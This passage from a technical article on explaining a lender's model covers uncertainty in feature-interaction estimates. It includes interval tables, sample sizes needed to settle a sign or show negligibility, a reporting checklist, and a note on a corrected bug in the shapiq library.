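| Savings, housing | 0.003 | −0.006 to 0.012 | 1.1 | report as negligible |
| Earlier loans, late payments | 0.021 | −0.017 to 0.059 | 0.75 | withhold |

For savings and housing, the allowance for rare contexts is 6/900, or about 0.007. It widens the interval to about −0.013 to 0.019, still inside the negligible range. This pair has the highest instability ratio of the five, so a threshold of 0.1 on that ratio would have rejected one of the clearest results.

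The interval for earlier loans and late payments includes zero but extends well beyond 0.02, so the interaction could be negligible or three times the lower limit for age and job. If the estimate of 0.021 is correct, the lender needs about 55,000 calls for an 80% chance of establishing the sign. If the interaction is zero, the lender needs about 77,000 calls to show that it is negligible. The lender makes no claim about this pair but still lists its interval, because leaving the pair out would suggest that the two features do not interact.

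Step 6 needed no separate runs because every context had its own background example. If the exact interaction between income and debt has a standard deviation of 0.1 across applicants, a fixed sample of 100 background examples would give a background error of 0.01, which alone is more than the standard error from all 1,600 contexts.

### What to report

Readers can judge or repeat an explanation only if they know the following:

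- The interaction index and order, since the same pair can have different values under different indices.
- The model output being explained, including the class and the unit. A probability and its log-odds have different interactions.
- The masking method, the source and number of background examples, and whether each run drew new ones.
- The estimator, its settings and the software version.
- The budget in evaluations of the value function, and in model calls if each evaluation takes several.
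- The number of independent runs and what changed between them.
- An interval for every pair, its confidence level and whether that level applies to each pair or to all of them together.
- Any negligible range, with the reason for choosing it, and the pairs that the analyst withheld.

Software versions matter because a programming error can produce the same wrong explanation in every run. Muschalik and colleagues document that version 1.8.0 of shapiq corrected one such error. When users of some two-class tree models asked for the explanation for class 0, shapiq had returned the one for class 1, in which the interactions have the opposite signs. Another correction fixed the code that replaces absent features, which had calculated the baseline from all background rows but the coalition values from a subsample.

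The sample output for the same version records the index, the highest order, the number of players, the budget and whether the values are estimates. It omits standard errors and a description of the background data, so an analyst has to add both.

### The objection that checking costs too much

A company that explains thousands of predictions a day cannot spend an hour on each. Its main option is to make weaker claims. In the worked case, determining only the signs of the five pairwise interactions would take about 21,000 calls, compared with 74,000 for their values. An explanation that names only the two or three clearest interactions may need even fewer.

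Repeating runs also need not add much computation. Averaging estimators can split a fixed number of evaluations among ten runs, and the bootstrap needs no further model calls. For a regression or a surrogate, the company can make full repeats on a small random sample of predictions. If it explains 1,000 predictions with 2,000 evaluations each, repeating 20 of them nine more times adds 360,000 evaluations to the original two million, or 18%. This sample shows the typical error for such predictions but can miss an unusual one, so it supports claims about the explanations as a group better than a claim about one customer.

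Showing that an interaction is negligible takes more samples than establishing the sign of an interaction at the edge of the negligible range, so a company with a small budget often cannot rule out interactions that matter. It can still publish the strongest interactions it has established, as long as it does not claim that the remaining pairs have no interaction.
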